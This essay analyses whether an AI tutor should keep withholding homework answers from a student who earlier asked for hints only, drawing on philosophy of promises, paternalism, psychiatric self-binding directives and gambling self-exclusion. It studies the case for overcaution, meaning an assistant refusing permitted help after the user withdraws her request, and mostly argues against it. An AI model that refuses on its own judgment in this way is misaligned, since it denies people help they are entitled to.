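Hobbes's argument moves too fast. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, borrows a reply from the philosopher G. A. Cohen: a sovereign who can repeal a law still has to obey it until he does. Muñoz puts Hobbes's assumption into symbols, with ◊p meaning "p is permissible":

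◊◊p → ◊p

Something can be impermissible even when it is permissible to make it permissible. For example, you may ask your neighbour Carol whether you can ride her bicycle, and you may ride it if she agrees, but you may not take it before you have asked. Similarly, the assistant may ask Lena whether she wants to drop the rule, but it may not print the answer under each hint on the grounds that she could drop it.

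The earlier request therefore has some authority, but only until she withdraws it. Three replies try to give it more.

### Can the request set its own terms of release?

When Lena wrote "even if I ask for the answer", she may have been setting the terms for releasing the assistant from her request, and ruling out a bare demand. People often make arrangements like this. A customer might tell the bank to ignore phone instructions and act only on a signed letter. If the customer then phones, the bank should refuse, and nobody would think the customer had lost control of the account.

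This reply is partly right. "Just give me the answer" is the message the student told the assistant to disregard, so it doesn't obviously release the assistant from her earlier request. "I don't want the hints rule any more" is different because it is about the rule itself. If she had added "even if I say I don't want the rule", she would have been trying to prevent herself from cancelling the rule at all. By Parfit's principle, a student of sound mind could waive that clause too.

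A critic could object that this makes everything depend on wording, and that Lena will soon learn which sentence works. She probably will, though typing it may bother her as much as deleting the Study token would. If she types it, the assistant will have a much clearer message than before.

### Can she give up the power for a while?

Perhaps Lena also gave up her power to release the assistant until the problem set was done. According to Muñoz, Daniel Kading thought a promisee could lose this power by promising not to use it or by giving it to a third party.

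Lena could promise the assistant that she won't release it from its promise, but this doesn't work well here. She may be doing wrong if she releases it anyway, but the release could still take effect, just as someone who promised not to sell a car can still sell it. The assistant could also let Lena off her promise, since she made it to the assistant. It would then be deciding for itself whether its own promise still held, which brings back Hobbes's problem.

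Giving a friend the power to release the assistant makes more sense. The friend has no deadline and can listen to reasons, and the assistant no longer has to decide whether to release itself. Still, it isn't clear that the transfer can be final. If Lena tells the friend and the assistant the next morning that the arrangement is over, it would be odd for them to insist on it.

The law generally doesn't help people who want to bind themselves. As Schelling explains, an American can agree to pay a weight-loss camp only if it succeeds in keeping them there, but can't legally bind the camp to hold them after they ask to leave. The law also doesn't recognize a vow made only to oneself, because a promise needs someone to receive it. When the law does guard against impulsive decisions, it mainly does so by requiring a delay. An assistant that waited until morning to act on Lena's withdrawal of her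 request would be following that model, and she would be giving up her power to reverse the request for one night.

### Promises to oneself

Lena may also have made a promise to herself. Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, argues that we can make such promises even though we can release ourselves from them, and that they matter because they can help give us effective authority over ourselves. For Rosati, the real difficulty is telling whether someone has released themselves from a promise or simply broken it. If every breach counted as a release, nobody could break a promise to themselves.

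Paul Schofield doubts that promises to oneself can bind anyone in the way duties normally do. He compares a person who can waive a duty to herself to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, replies that releasing oneself is harder than that, drawing on Yuliya Kanygina's view that it takes reflective endorsement. In Kanygina's example, a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado, while a leading scientist does the same after weighing the risk against a possible breakthrough. Only the scientist releases herself from the duty not to harm herself.

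Schaab's own account ties each duty to a role. A philosopher who owes it to himself to finish a paper can release himself only for reasons he has as a philosopher, and wanting to play video games isn't one. On either account, Lena's wish to go to bed might not release her from her promise to herself.

This is probably the strongest argument for the earlier request, but using it to justify a refusal has two problems. First, it concerns what Lena owes herself, and a duty to oneself doesn't automatically give anyone else the right to enforce it. Muñoz leaves open whether it makes sense to enforce such duties with demands or threats. Second, the test is stricter than the one people use with each other. If you promised a friend a lift to the airport and she lets you off because she can't be bothered to travel, you don't have to check whether she endorses this on reflection. You are free of the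 promise unless something has clouded her judgment.

(Richard Holton and Michael Bratman defend keeping resolutions without treating them as promises, and their work comes up in the section on lapses.)

### Is refusing her paternalism?

It seems strange to call a refusal paternalistic when the student asked for it. Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986), a study of the limits of criminal law, distinguishes two views about when it is legitimate to interfere with someone for their own good. *Soft paternalism* allows interference only when the person's choice isn't voluntary enough to count as their own, or for long enough to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* also allows it when a competent adult has chosen voluntarily. Mill's example of stopping a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge fits the soft version, since the man presumably doesn't know about the danger and doesn't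 want to fall into the river.

Whether refusing Lena is paternalistic depends partly on the assistant's reason. If it refuses because she told it to, it is following her instructions, but if it refuses because it has concluded that she will learn more, it is overruling her for her own good and using her earlier request as an excuse. If the instruction was a mistake and she withdraws it, an assistant that was only following it has no reason to keep refusing, while one that is trying to improve her calculus still does.

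Lena's consent on Sunday can't cover everything that happens afterwards, because people can normally withdraw consent. A patient who agreed to an operation last week can still refuse it in the hospital. Once Lena has clearly withdrawn her request, an assistant that keeps withholding answers for the sake of her learning is practising hard paternalism.

If the student is tired when she asks for the answer, soft paternalism would justify the assistant in asking whether she means it, or perhaps in making her wait a short time, but not in refusing until the problem set is due. Feinberg sets a higher standard for a voluntary choice when the choice is riskier and harder to undo. One calculus answer carries little risk, and she can still practise on other problems the next day, so even a rather tired choice is voluntary enough.

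An assistant that declines to write something for Lena can be paternalistic without coercing her, just as a librarian is when he won't hand over a book because the reader would be better off without it. A defender might point to the lack of coercion, and it does make any wrong to Lena small, since she isn't tied to a mast and Feinberg was writing about a state that can put people in prison.

### Where most of these positions agree

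Most of these writers could accept a refusal on Wednesday if the following conditions held:

- Lena set the limit herself, in reasonably good conditions, and foresaw the kind of demand she is now making.
- The limit is narrow and ends soon, so she gives up little and can use what she learns from one week when deciding about the next.
- Her demand contains no new information and doesn't withdraw the request.
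- She has a way to withdraw it that she can actually use, even if it takes a little longer than asking for the answer.

Hobbes would still deny that the student had ever bound herself, but an assistant that accepted his view could keep following Sunday's instruction until she cancelled it. Dworkin and Mill could accept the arrangement because she stays competent and can end it. Schelling might say that the assistant was taking sides between her earlier and later requests, though on very little evidence and with very little at stake.

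What Lena must say to withdraw her request at 11 pm depends on which standard applies. If releasing the assistant works like releasing a friend from a promise, one clear sentence is enough, however tired she is. If Kanygina's standard for duties to oneself also applied here, the sentence would have to express something Lena endorses on reflection, and the assistant would have to judge that from a few typed words. The standard for releasing a friend seems better, because the promise at issue is the assistant's promise to Lena. "Just give me the answer" doesn't clearly meet even that standard, since it could mean that she is dropping the rule or only that she wishes she hadn't made it.

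## How do psychiatry and gambling services treat people who try to revoke?

Psychiatrists and gambling services follow very different rules when someone tries to cancel an earlier request. A Dutch psychiatrist can treat a patient who refuses, if the patient agreed to this in advance and has since lost the ability to make the decision. GAMSTOP, a British scheme that blocks people from online gambling at their own request, won't lift the block early and doesn't assess the person's state of mind.

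### How a self-binding directive works

A *self-binding directive* is a document in which someone with a recurring mental illness agrees in advance to compulsory treatment during a future crisis. Supporters have promoted the idea since the 1970s, often calling it a Ulysses contract. Unlike an ordinary psychiatric advance directive, a self-binding directive can't be revoked in the circumstances it covers, according to the German study *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*.

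The Netherlands has had legal rules for these directives since 2008 and revised them in 2020. Suppose Anna has bipolar disorder and tends to stop taking her medication when she becomes manic. The text of the Dutch law on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications website, sets out what she has to do:

1. Anna writes the directive while she is well, together with the clinician responsible for her care. She must be at least 16 and able to weigh up her own interests, and an independent doctor or other approved expert has to confirm that she can.
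2. They describe the circumstances in which she must receive treatment to prevent serious harm. For Anna, these might be several nights without sleep after she has stopped her medication.
3. They specify what staff may do against her will, for how long at most, and when they must stop. They also decide how long the directive stays valid and which relatives staff should contact.
4. Anna, the clinician and the medical director sign it.

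If the signs appear and Anna refuses treatment, a psychiatrist examines her and a judge decides whether to authorize it. Much depends on her *decision-making capacity*, her ability to make the decision about treatment. According to the government's notes on a draft amendment, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting*, the directive should still apply if she resists but can't weigh up her interests at that moment. If she can, the law's general principle is that staff respect her wishes, unless her life is in immediate danger or others are at serious risk.

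Under the Dutch rule, Anna can withdraw the directive only by the procedure she used to make it. An independent doctor must first confirm her capacity, so she can't cancel it during a manic episode just by saying she has changed her mind. She can withdraw it a month later, when she is well.

### What people with bipolar disorder think of it

Most of the evidence on whether patients want such directives concerns people who have never had one. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to about 20,000 people in late 2017. Of the 932 respondents who reported a clinical diagnosis, 77% thought it was a good idea for a person's advance plan to apply even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode. Another 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

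The true level of support is probably lower. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers, and those interested in planning ahead were presumably more likely to complete it. Respondents also read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea.

Of the 565 people who explained their answer clearly enough to analyse, 463 were in favor. Among those supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking, and 13% mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One supporter who already had such an arrangement with staff wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

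About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the plan. Four in ten thought that what a person wants during an episode is still valid, and the same share objected that overruling it harms people's rights or dignity. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but didn't expect to convince a psychiatrist of this. A few objected instead because they trusted a doctor's judgment in a crisis more than a plan written the year before.

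About 36% of the supporters had been in compulsory detention, compared with 25% of the opponents, so having experienced compulsory treatment doesn't by itself explain the opposition. There were so few opponents that the difference may be due to chance.

Gergel and colleagues note that most respondents, on both sides, seemed to assume that a directive takes effect only once a person has lost capacity. Some ethicists have proposed directives that apply whether or not the person still has capacity, which Gergel and colleagues call the most controversial model. By contrast, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish both capacity assessments and involuntary treatment.

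### What happened when the Dutch made it law

Very few Dutch patients have a directive, even though the law has allowed them since 2008. van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most saw greater autonomy as the main benefit. Several said that a directive allows treatment before a crisis becomes dangerous, and the policy expert thought that having one gave some patients enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. People who had made directives were likely to approve of them, and the researchers didn't measure whether patients with directives did any better.

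The interviews are most useful on what goes wrong:

- It can be hard to tell whether the named circumstances have arisen. One patient's directive allowed for some excitement, but she found it difficult to say when excitement became mild mania.
- Staff may not know that the directive exists. One patient had asked for medication immediately on admission but went without it for a week, because the outpatient team hadn't told the ward.
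- The directive may be out of date, or ask for something the hospital can't provide.

Like the ward that hadn't heard about the directive, an assistant may know nothing of Sunday's request if Lena opens a new chat.

Courts have also been too slow. A patient can deteriorate within days, but getting authorization for treatment can take over four weeks, according to a three-country comparison also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. The official evaluation of the law by Legemaate, Nuijen and colleagues (2022), *Evaluatie Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg en Wet zorg en dwang*, led the government to draft changes. The government's general explanation of the draft, *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd* (Internetconsultatie.nl), says the evaluators found that the law hadn't yet met its aims. It adds that professionals rarely use directives because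 the procedure is unclear, and apply for an ordinary court order to be safe. Sometimes they have to resort to an emergency measure, which the patient wrote the directive to avoid.

The draft would require judges to rule within three working days and would allow temporary treatment in the meantime. Ministers sent it out for advice in May 2025, according to the Hoge Raad's *Advies wetsvoorstel Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*. Officiële bekendmakingen's *Wetgeving in te dienen bij de Tweede Kamer* doesn't list it among the health bills due in parliament between spring 2026 and early 2027, so the slow procedure may last a while.

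The safeguards that make it acceptable to overrule Anna also make the directive hard to use. That difficulty is reasonable when the alternative is detaining someone on the basis of an old form, but it would be absurd for homework.

### Gambling services go by the date

In *self-exclusion*, a gambler asks to be shut out of gambling for a set time. GAMSTOP's *History* describes the British online scheme. A person enters their details, chooses a minimum period of six months, one year or five years, and has their identity checked within a few minutes. They can't remove the exclusion during that period.

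GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired How do I remove it* explains that an exclusion continues for another seven years after the minimum period unless the person ends it. To do so, they sign in, request a verification code and phone GAMSTOP between 10 am and 8 pm. In a short call, GAMSTOP checks that they are comfortable with the decision. Someone who decides at 11 pm to start gambling again therefore has to wait at least 11 hours.

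GAMSTOP doesn't assess whether a gambler has lost capacity, and most people who want to return early could presumably pass a capacity test. The scheme therefore holds competent adults to an earlier request, which Dutch psychiatry normally avoids. This is easier to accept for several reasons. GAMSTOP only keeps people away from a product and doesn't do anything to their bodies. They choose how long the exclusion lasts and can find out beforehand that they won't be able to end it early. An organization separate from the gambling companies runs the exclusion, so a company that would profit from their return can't let them back in.

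People with a gambling problem also lose little from an unbreakable limit, and much less than Lena would. It had to stay easy for her to back out because on some evenings taking the answer is the better choice, but it is hard to think of an evening when someone with a gambling problem would be better off placing a bet.

### Does self-exclusion work?

According to the Swedish population survey *Who chooses to enroll in a new national gambling self-exclusion system?*, recent reviews call the evidence for gambling self-exclusion limited, although people who excluded themselves from casinos and similar venues tended to be doing better afterwards than before. The Swiss study *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* also reports that reviews find reductions in gambling. But most people are in distress when they sign up, and some would have improved anyway, so before-and-after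 comparisons probably overstate how well the schemes work.

The closest parallel to GAMSTOP is Sweden's national scheme, Spelpaus ("gambling break"), which started in 2019 and covers all licensed gambling, online and in person. In a May 2020 survey of 997 online gamblers, *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) found that 7% had used it. About three and a half years after the launch, *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* put the share at 9% of past-year gamblers. The two surveys covered somewhat different groups, but a fair number of people clearly choose such a strict limit.

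The later survey found that many people gambled despite having excluded themselves, and that this might have become more common within a year. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* reports that patients in treatment for gambling disorder most often got around Spelpaus by using sites without a Swedish licence, which the scheme doesn't cover. Patients who got around it were also more likely to have other psychiatric conditions, so self-exclusion may work least well for those with the most problems. These patients aren't typical of everyone who signs up, though, because people who signed up and then stopped gambling had less reason to seek treatment.

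The same gap exists elsewhere. *Self-exclusion from gambling*, a review of seven jurisdictions, notes that online self-exclusion applies only to companies with a local licence. It cites an estimate that unregulated gambling makes up about a third of all gambling in Norway.

A scheme with such a gap can still help, since a gambler has to find an unlicensed site and trust it with their money. Lena has a much easier way out, because the chatbot she would switch to is probably one she already uses. (How often students do switch, and whether a waiting period changes that, comes up in the section on an assistant's options.)

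### How Lena's case compares

| | Dutch directive | GAMSTOP | Lena's earlier request |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the person objecting | Has lost capacity | Usually competent, and nobody checks | Competent, though tired |
| Harm at stake | Suicide or other serious harm | Debt, addiction | Less practice before an exam |
| Length of the limit | Up to the maximum in the directive | At least six months | A few days |
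| Safeguards | Independent doctor, three signatures, judge | Identity check, fixed periods, phone call to leave | None yet |
| Alternatives outside it | Almost none once a judge has ruled | Unlicensed sites | Another chatbot, within a minute |

These limits vary in firmness mostly because the harms they guard against vary. Gergel and colleagues cite an estimate that a third to a half of people with bipolar disorder attempt suicide at least once. That risk can justify a few weeks of unwanted treatment, and losing one's savings can justify six months without betting. Getting one calculus answer does Lena very little harm by comparison.

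The short limit and the easy way out favor the opposite conclusion. If the assistant wrongly refuses her, she loses an evening at most, and she can get the answer elsewhere. But because she can get it elsewhere, a justified refusal also does little good.

### What a tutor could borrow

Lena specified when the limit applies but not when it should be lifted, and a Dutch directive has to cover both. Even the looser "No answers until I've tried" would need the clause "unless the problem has a mistake in it", so that she could get help with the misprint in problem 4 without revoking anything. An assistant can check for an attempt more easily than a nurse can tell excitement from mild mania, although a student could fake an attempt by pasting in nonsense.

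A fixed end date suits Lena too, but GAMSTOP's rule that the limit continues after that date does not. That default protects people who would otherwise drift back into gambling. If Lena's limit carried over from one problem set to the next, it would soon apply to work she hadn't thought about when she set it. Patients and professionals have the same worry about old directives. The limit should end with the problem set, and she can ask for another if she was glad of it.

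She could also agree to a delay before a cancellation takes effect. GAMSTOP's opening hours in effect impose one, but the length matters. If her problem set is due at 9 am on Thursday, a wait from 11 pm until 10 am is the same as a refusal. An hour would still leave her time to use the answer and give her a reason to try the problem again while she waits.

The tutor could instead follow the Dutch rule on withdrawal and let Lena cancel the limit by the same procedure she used to create it. She set it with one typed sentence, so one clear typed sentence would end it. If she had filled in a short form about which problems it covers and why she wanted it, she would have to fill in the form again to cancel. This seems fair, because a student who put more thought into setting the limit would also have to put more thought into dropping it. But a three-minute form would not be enough to keep her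 working on an ordinary evening.

Finally, someone else could act as a witness. Anna's clinician can't certify her capacity alone, because the law requires an independent opinion. Lena might send a copy of her request to a friend in the same course, who could later remind her what she had said or tell her that the instructor had dropped problem 4. The witness wouldn't need any power to overrule her, but would have to be optional, since the Dutch experience suggests that few people use an arrangement that needs several other people's cooperation.

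### What doesn't carry over

An assistant can't justify refusing Lena in the way a psychiatrist justifies refusing Anna. Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time, and Lena is deciding whether to look at the answer to a calculus problem. At 11 pm, she knows what the answer is for, what she will miss by reading it and when the exam is. She may give the exam less weight than she did on Sunday, but she can still weigh it. If present bias counted as incapacity, hardly anyone would be competent to make ordinary decisions.

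The student's tiredness changes little here. According to the notes on the Dutch draft, carers should presume capacity and use formal tests of it sparingly. An assistant that inferred incapacity from the time of day and a five-word message would do the opposite, without an examination or a judge to correct it. If the student clearly withdrew her request and the assistant still refused, it would be applying the most controversial model of self-binding directives to homework.

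GAMSTOP is a better precedent for refusing Lena, since it does hold competent people to what they asked for. An app could copy it by offering to lock full solutions until Friday and telling her, before she confirms, that nobody can lift the lock early. The refusal would then follow from terms she had accepted, and the assistant wouldn't have to judge her state of mind. An ordinary assistant has no such terms to rely on if it decides for itself that she can't take back one sentence from Sunday. But GAMSTOP's firmness makes sense because the harm is serious and nobody needs to place a bet. Lena may well need an answer, and giving her one would do too little harm to justify leaving her stuck with a misprint until Friday.

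## How can a lapse be told from a change of mind?

A lock that nobody can lift until Friday keeps answers from Lena whether she has run into a misprint or is merely tired. To help her with the misprint but hold her to her plan when she is tired, the assistant has to tell the two apart, possibly from a five-word message. Philosophers have proposed tests for when a person should stick to an earlier decision. These tests suggest some signs to look for in a chat, but the signs are weak and students can fake several of them.

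### When temptation changes her judgment

Asking Lena what she now thinks is best wouldn't settle whether she has lapsed or changed her mind. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) argues that temptation often changes a person's judgment, whereas philosophers traditionally describe weakness of will as acting against one's judgment, like a student who watches a film while thinking she should be working. A person who gives in may be doing what seems best at that moment, though it wouldn't have seemed best when she was calmer. So if Lena says, "I've thought about it, and I'd be better off seeing the answer," that could be a considered view or a product of the temptation.

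According to Holton's later work, as described in Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), people who expect to give in are uncomfortable believing that giving in is a mistake, and the easiest way to end the discomfort is to change the belief. A student about to take the answer therefore has a motive to decide that the hints weren't teaching her much.

Holton defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution is an intention meant partly to withstand desires the person expects to have later, and a student's request to withhold answers "even if I ask for the answer" fits this well. But some revisions are reasonable. Suppose someone resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and after a day is far thirstier than expected. Holton thinks it would be stubborn to carry on, because the reason for the resolution was trivial and the desire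 to drink is strong and justified.

Holton also argues that someone who drops a resolution after becoming convinced that it rested on a false premise isn't weak-willed. This holds even if the new belief is unreasonable, unless the temptation itself produced it. If Lena writes that problem 4 is impossible, she may be wrong without having lapsed. But her wish to stop may also have led her to believe it.

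The test is hardest to apply when the discovery is about the work itself. Lena would write "I had no idea these would take four hours" if the problems really took 16 units of effort instead of the 10 she expected, but a tired student might write the same when the work was no harder than expected. *How Temptation Works* (Schwenkler, 2024) discusses a similar case of Holton's, in which a man resolves to run every morning. When the alarm goes off, he thinks that he made the decision without realizing what early runs involve. This may be true, but he may also think it because he wants to stay in bed.

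Holton's defense of sticking to resolutions depends on why the person is reconsidering. A resolution gives them a reason not to reconsider when the prompt is the desire it was meant to withstand. Once they are reconsidering, the resolution is only one consideration among many. In the lecture notes *Strength of Will* (Holton, 2009), Holton adds that it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that one should change course, and then not do so. If Lena has already thought it through and decided against the hints, this argument gives her little reason to continue with them, and an assistant even less reason to make her.

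### Will she regret it?

Michael Bratman looks to the person's later attitude instead of their current judgment. Holton gives the test in two parts, and both must hold for it to favor the earlier decision:

- If she sticks to the plan, she will be glad at the end that she did.
- If she drops the plan, she will regret it at the end.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, describes someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. They know that drinking more will seem better once they are there, and that they would regret it later. Lena's demand looks like a lapse in this sense if by Friday she would be glad to have done the problems and sorry to have copied the answers.

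In the abstract of *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014), Bratman limits the argument to cases without relevant new information, so the test wouldn't apply to Lena if she found a misprint. In another of Bratman's examples, a law student who still plans to earn a degree may switch from criminal law to tort law after learning something new, and would be stubborn to stick with criminal law despite a conclusive reason to switch. Similarly, if Lena writes "I'd learn more from one worked solution," she keeps her aim and changes only how she pursues it. That looks more like a reconsidered preference than giving up on calculus for the night would.

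Holton's hard case for the regret test is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and keeps renewing his commitment to whichever of them he is with. Everyone involved agrees that he should choose one and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret either choice, and if he is discontented, he will regret both. Either way, the test gives him no reason to keep his commitment, though he clearly should. Students differ in the same way. An easygoing student may never regret copying, even if she loses marks for it, while a self-critical one may regret copying if she copies and regret the lost evening if she doesn't. It therefore seems best to treat regret as Holton does, as a sign of a mistake and not as what makes the choice a mistake.

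The assistant also has to predict on Wednesday how Lena will feel on Friday. Her own prediction isn't much help because, as Schwenkler points out, tempted people are often confident that giving in will make them happy, and sometimes they are right. Her past reactions are probably a better guide. If she took the answers two weeks ago and wrote the next day that she wished she hadn't, the assistant has some reason to expect her to regret it again.

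### Getting the answer without dropping the rule

Holton and Bratman mostly consider people who reopen a decision, but Schwenkler argues that people can also break a decision without taking it back. In Schwenkler's example, an academic decides to finish a section of a paper by noon. The academic then spends the morning on coffee, email and reformatting the bibliography, each of which seems compatible with writing. The excuses often contain the word "only" or "just", as in "it's only a short break".

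Lena could lapse gradually by asking for hints. She might ask for just the first line, then only whether the sign is right, then just the integral, saying she can do the rest. None of these messages clearly breaks the rule, because "hints" doesn't specify how much help is too much. After five of them, she has the answer. An assistant that waits for an open demand would miss this kind of lapse. But any of the messages could be a fair request, especially if the step is routine algebra she mastered years ago.

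A student may also demand an answer because they have forgotten their earlier request, as some of the Python students forgot their contracts. In that case, the demand is neither a lapse nor a change of mind.

Schwenkler doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between giving in and reasonably changing one's mind, partly because people who give in often believe they are being reasonable. An assistant can at best estimate which is more likely.

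### Signs an assistant could look for

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact, such as a misprint | A change of mind, and the assistant can check it by trying the problem | Lena may be mistaken |
| A changed deadline | A change of mind | The assistant usually can't check it |
| A reason she probably foresaw, such as tiredness | A lapse, since she made the request with such evenings in mind | Tonight may be much worse than she expected |
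| Attempts already made | She wants to compare answers or is really stuck | She may have worked on paper, or pasted in nonsense |
| A late hour | Fatigue | She may always work at 11 pm |
| Repeated demands without reasons | Temptation | The hints may be bad |

Misprints and changed deadlines are the most useful signs of a change of mind, because Lena couldn't have taken them into account when she made her request on Sunday. Her request would be easier to interpret if she had said then which reasons for revealing an answer she was ruling out.

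The hour at which a student asks for the answer should count for little in judging whether the request is a lapse. Holton supports the link between tiredness and giving in partly with experiments on "ego depletion". In one, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolate gave up sooner on a puzzle. Large replications have since found little or no such effect. In the programming course, working close to the deadline also didn't seem to explain which students pressed "See Solution".

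Another sign, from research on help-seeking, is the kind of help a student asks for. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models for Learning Purposes*, Ibitoye and Popoola (2026) explain the usual distinction between *instrumental* help, which is the minimum a student needs to continue reasoning alone, and *executive* help, where the student hands over both the task and the thinking. A student who says "Just give me the answer" may want to check their own work, even though the request sounds executive. One of the 225 students in their survey reported using AI to check answers when there was no answer key, and some of the students who pressed "See Solution" also gave checking as their reason. The kind of help Lena asks for is also better evidence of what she will learn than of whether she has changed her mind, since she could calmly decide to let the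 assistant do one problem for her.

Designers of tutoring software have looked in students' logs for two patterns that resemble what an assistant might see. Vincent Aleven and colleagues used the term *help abuse* for behavior such as clicking rapidly through a series of hints to reach the last one, which gives the answer away. *Wheel-spinning* is practicing a skill repeatedly without mastering it. In a chat, both might appear as a string of short, irritable messages, but they call for opposite responses, because a student who is wheel-spinning needs more help or a different kind.

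A detector could spot either pattern accurately without being accurate at spotting lapses. Even a perfect detector of help abuse would show only that Lena had skipped the hints, not whether she would endorse that on reflection. To measure how accurately a detector spots lapses, researchers would have to compare its results with what students said some days later about their demands.

A chat also contains less evidence than a tutoring program's logs. In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,290 prompts from 71 students in a Japanese Python course, written over 635 sessions, or about two per session. The same students submitted code 17,190 times, about 13 times for every prompt, so an assistant that saw only the chats would have missed most of their attempts.

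Many of these students used AI mainly to react to problems as they came up. Their patterns of asking weren't linked to significantly different scores, but students solved 98% of the tasks, so scores had little room to differ. Ma and colleagues draw a useful distinction between students who diagnose a problem before asking and those who keep requesting fixes without a diagnosis. If Lena writes "I set the derivative to zero and get no solution", that shows she has been working, whereas "Still wrong, fix it" may mean that she hasn't, or that she can't say what is wrong.

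### A worked example with made-up numbers

Liberman quotes the philosopher Brian Hedden's advice that people whose intentions are usually rational, and whose second thoughts often come from temptation, shouldn't reopen a decision without strong evidence that this case is different. We can estimate how strong that evidence has to be with Bayes' rule, a formula for how much evidence should change a probability. All the numbers here are illustrative.

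Suppose that 70% of Lena's later demands are lapses and 30% are real changes of mind. She gives a new reason in 10% of the lapses and in 60% of the changes of mind. If her message contains a new reason, the chance that it is a lapse is:

(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 ÷ 0.25 = 0.28

If it contains none, the chance is:

(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.63 ÷ 0.75 = 0.84

Suppose that withholding the answer, compared with giving it to the student, gains 2 in a lapse and loses 3 otherwise. If p is the chance of a lapse, withholding is better when 2p is greater than 3(1 − p), or p is above 0.6. The assistant should therefore give her the answer if she offers a new reason and withhold it if she doesn't.

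This rule is worth 0.9 per demand on average, compared with 0.5 for always withholding and 0 for always giving the answer. Under it, the assistant still refuses Lena in 40% of the cases where she has really changed her mind, because she didn't say why.

The result depends heavily on the gain of 2, which is realistic only if refusing also discourages a habit of asking. If withholding gained only 0.5 in a lapse, p would have to be above 0.86 to justify it, and p wouldn't be that high even when the student demands the answer without giving a reason.

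The result also depends on the starting figure of 0.7. For a student who rarely asks for answers and usually has a good reason when she does, 0.3 might be more realistic. A demand without a reason would then raise the chance of a lapse only to 0.49, so the assistant should comply.

An assistant also shouldn't count every repeated request as new evidence of a lapse. Someone who left out her reason the first time will probably leave it out the second time too, so the repetition adds very little. If Lena writes "just give me the answer" twice in a minute, treating the messages as independent wrongly raises the estimated chance of a lapse from 0.84 to 0.92.

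Lena is the best judge of how bad each mistake would be, and her decisions could show how she weighs them. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyzes how to infer a person's tradeoff between two kinds of mistake from a series of yes-or-no decisions, and finds that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain. Almost everyone decides clear cases the same way, so borderline cases reveal more about which mistake a person would rather risk. On Sunday, the assistant could describe a few borderline evenings and ask Lena whether it should refuse her on each.

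### What inconsistent choices can show

Several weeks of Lena's choices would be better evidence than one message. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers people's preferences from conflicting choices. Methods for inferring preferences from choices usually assume that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips. If someone smokes every day but wishes they didn't, a researcher using such a method may conclude that the person values smoking.

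The program instead allows for false beliefs and for a steep preference for whatever is close at hand. It considers many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs, impatience and tendency to slip. For each one, it works out how likely that person would be to make the observed choices, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | choices) ∝ P(choices | person) × P(person)

In one example, a woman walks toward a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started, so if she had set out for a donut, she would have gone there. The program infers either that her choice was fairly random or that she preferred the café, but not enough to resist the donuts once she was near them. In another example, someone chooses donuts twice and the café once, taking a longer route there to avoid the donut shop. The program assigns a 59% probability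 that this person prefers the café, whereas a version that doesn't model temptation infers a preference for donuts.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. For the three outings, 54% of 50 people thought the person preferred the café, which is within the margin of error of an even split. The judges' explanations of the woman's walk are more relevant to Lena. People who had already seen her go to the café twice rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. People who saw the walk without that history, and without knowing what she knew about the shops, more often suggested that she hadn't known about the closer shop or liked the second one better. An assistant in a new chat has similarly little information about Lena, so it has little basis for attributing her demand to temptation.

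The same method can be tried on Lena's two messages, using the earlier beta-delta numbers in place of the program's own discounting formula. Let V be how much better working seems to her than taking the answer. Allowing for some randomness, she chooses to work with probability e^V ÷ (e^V + 1). Treat Sunday's request as choosing to work and Wednesday's demand as choosing the answer. Four kinds of student would send this pair of messages with very different probabilities:

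| Kind of student | V on Sunday | V on Wednesday | Chance of both messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.6) | 3 | −1 | 70% |
| Unbiased, but the effort is 16 instead of 10 | 5 | −1 | 73% |
| Wants to work on both days | 5 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Wants the answer on both days | −5 | −5 | 0.7% |

The messages make it very unlikely that Lena wanted the same thing all along. But they can't show whether she is present-biased or has found out that the work is harder than she thought, and she is lapsing only if she is present-biased.

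Whether the student asks for the limit again the following Sunday would help distinguish the two explanations. If the next problem set is similar, a student who misjudged the effort now expects 16 and has only a 27% chance of asking again, compared with 95% for a present-biased student. If both explanations started out equally likely, a second request would raise the chance of present bias to about 77%. This evidence comes too late for Wednesday's decision, but the assistant could use it the next time she demands an answer.

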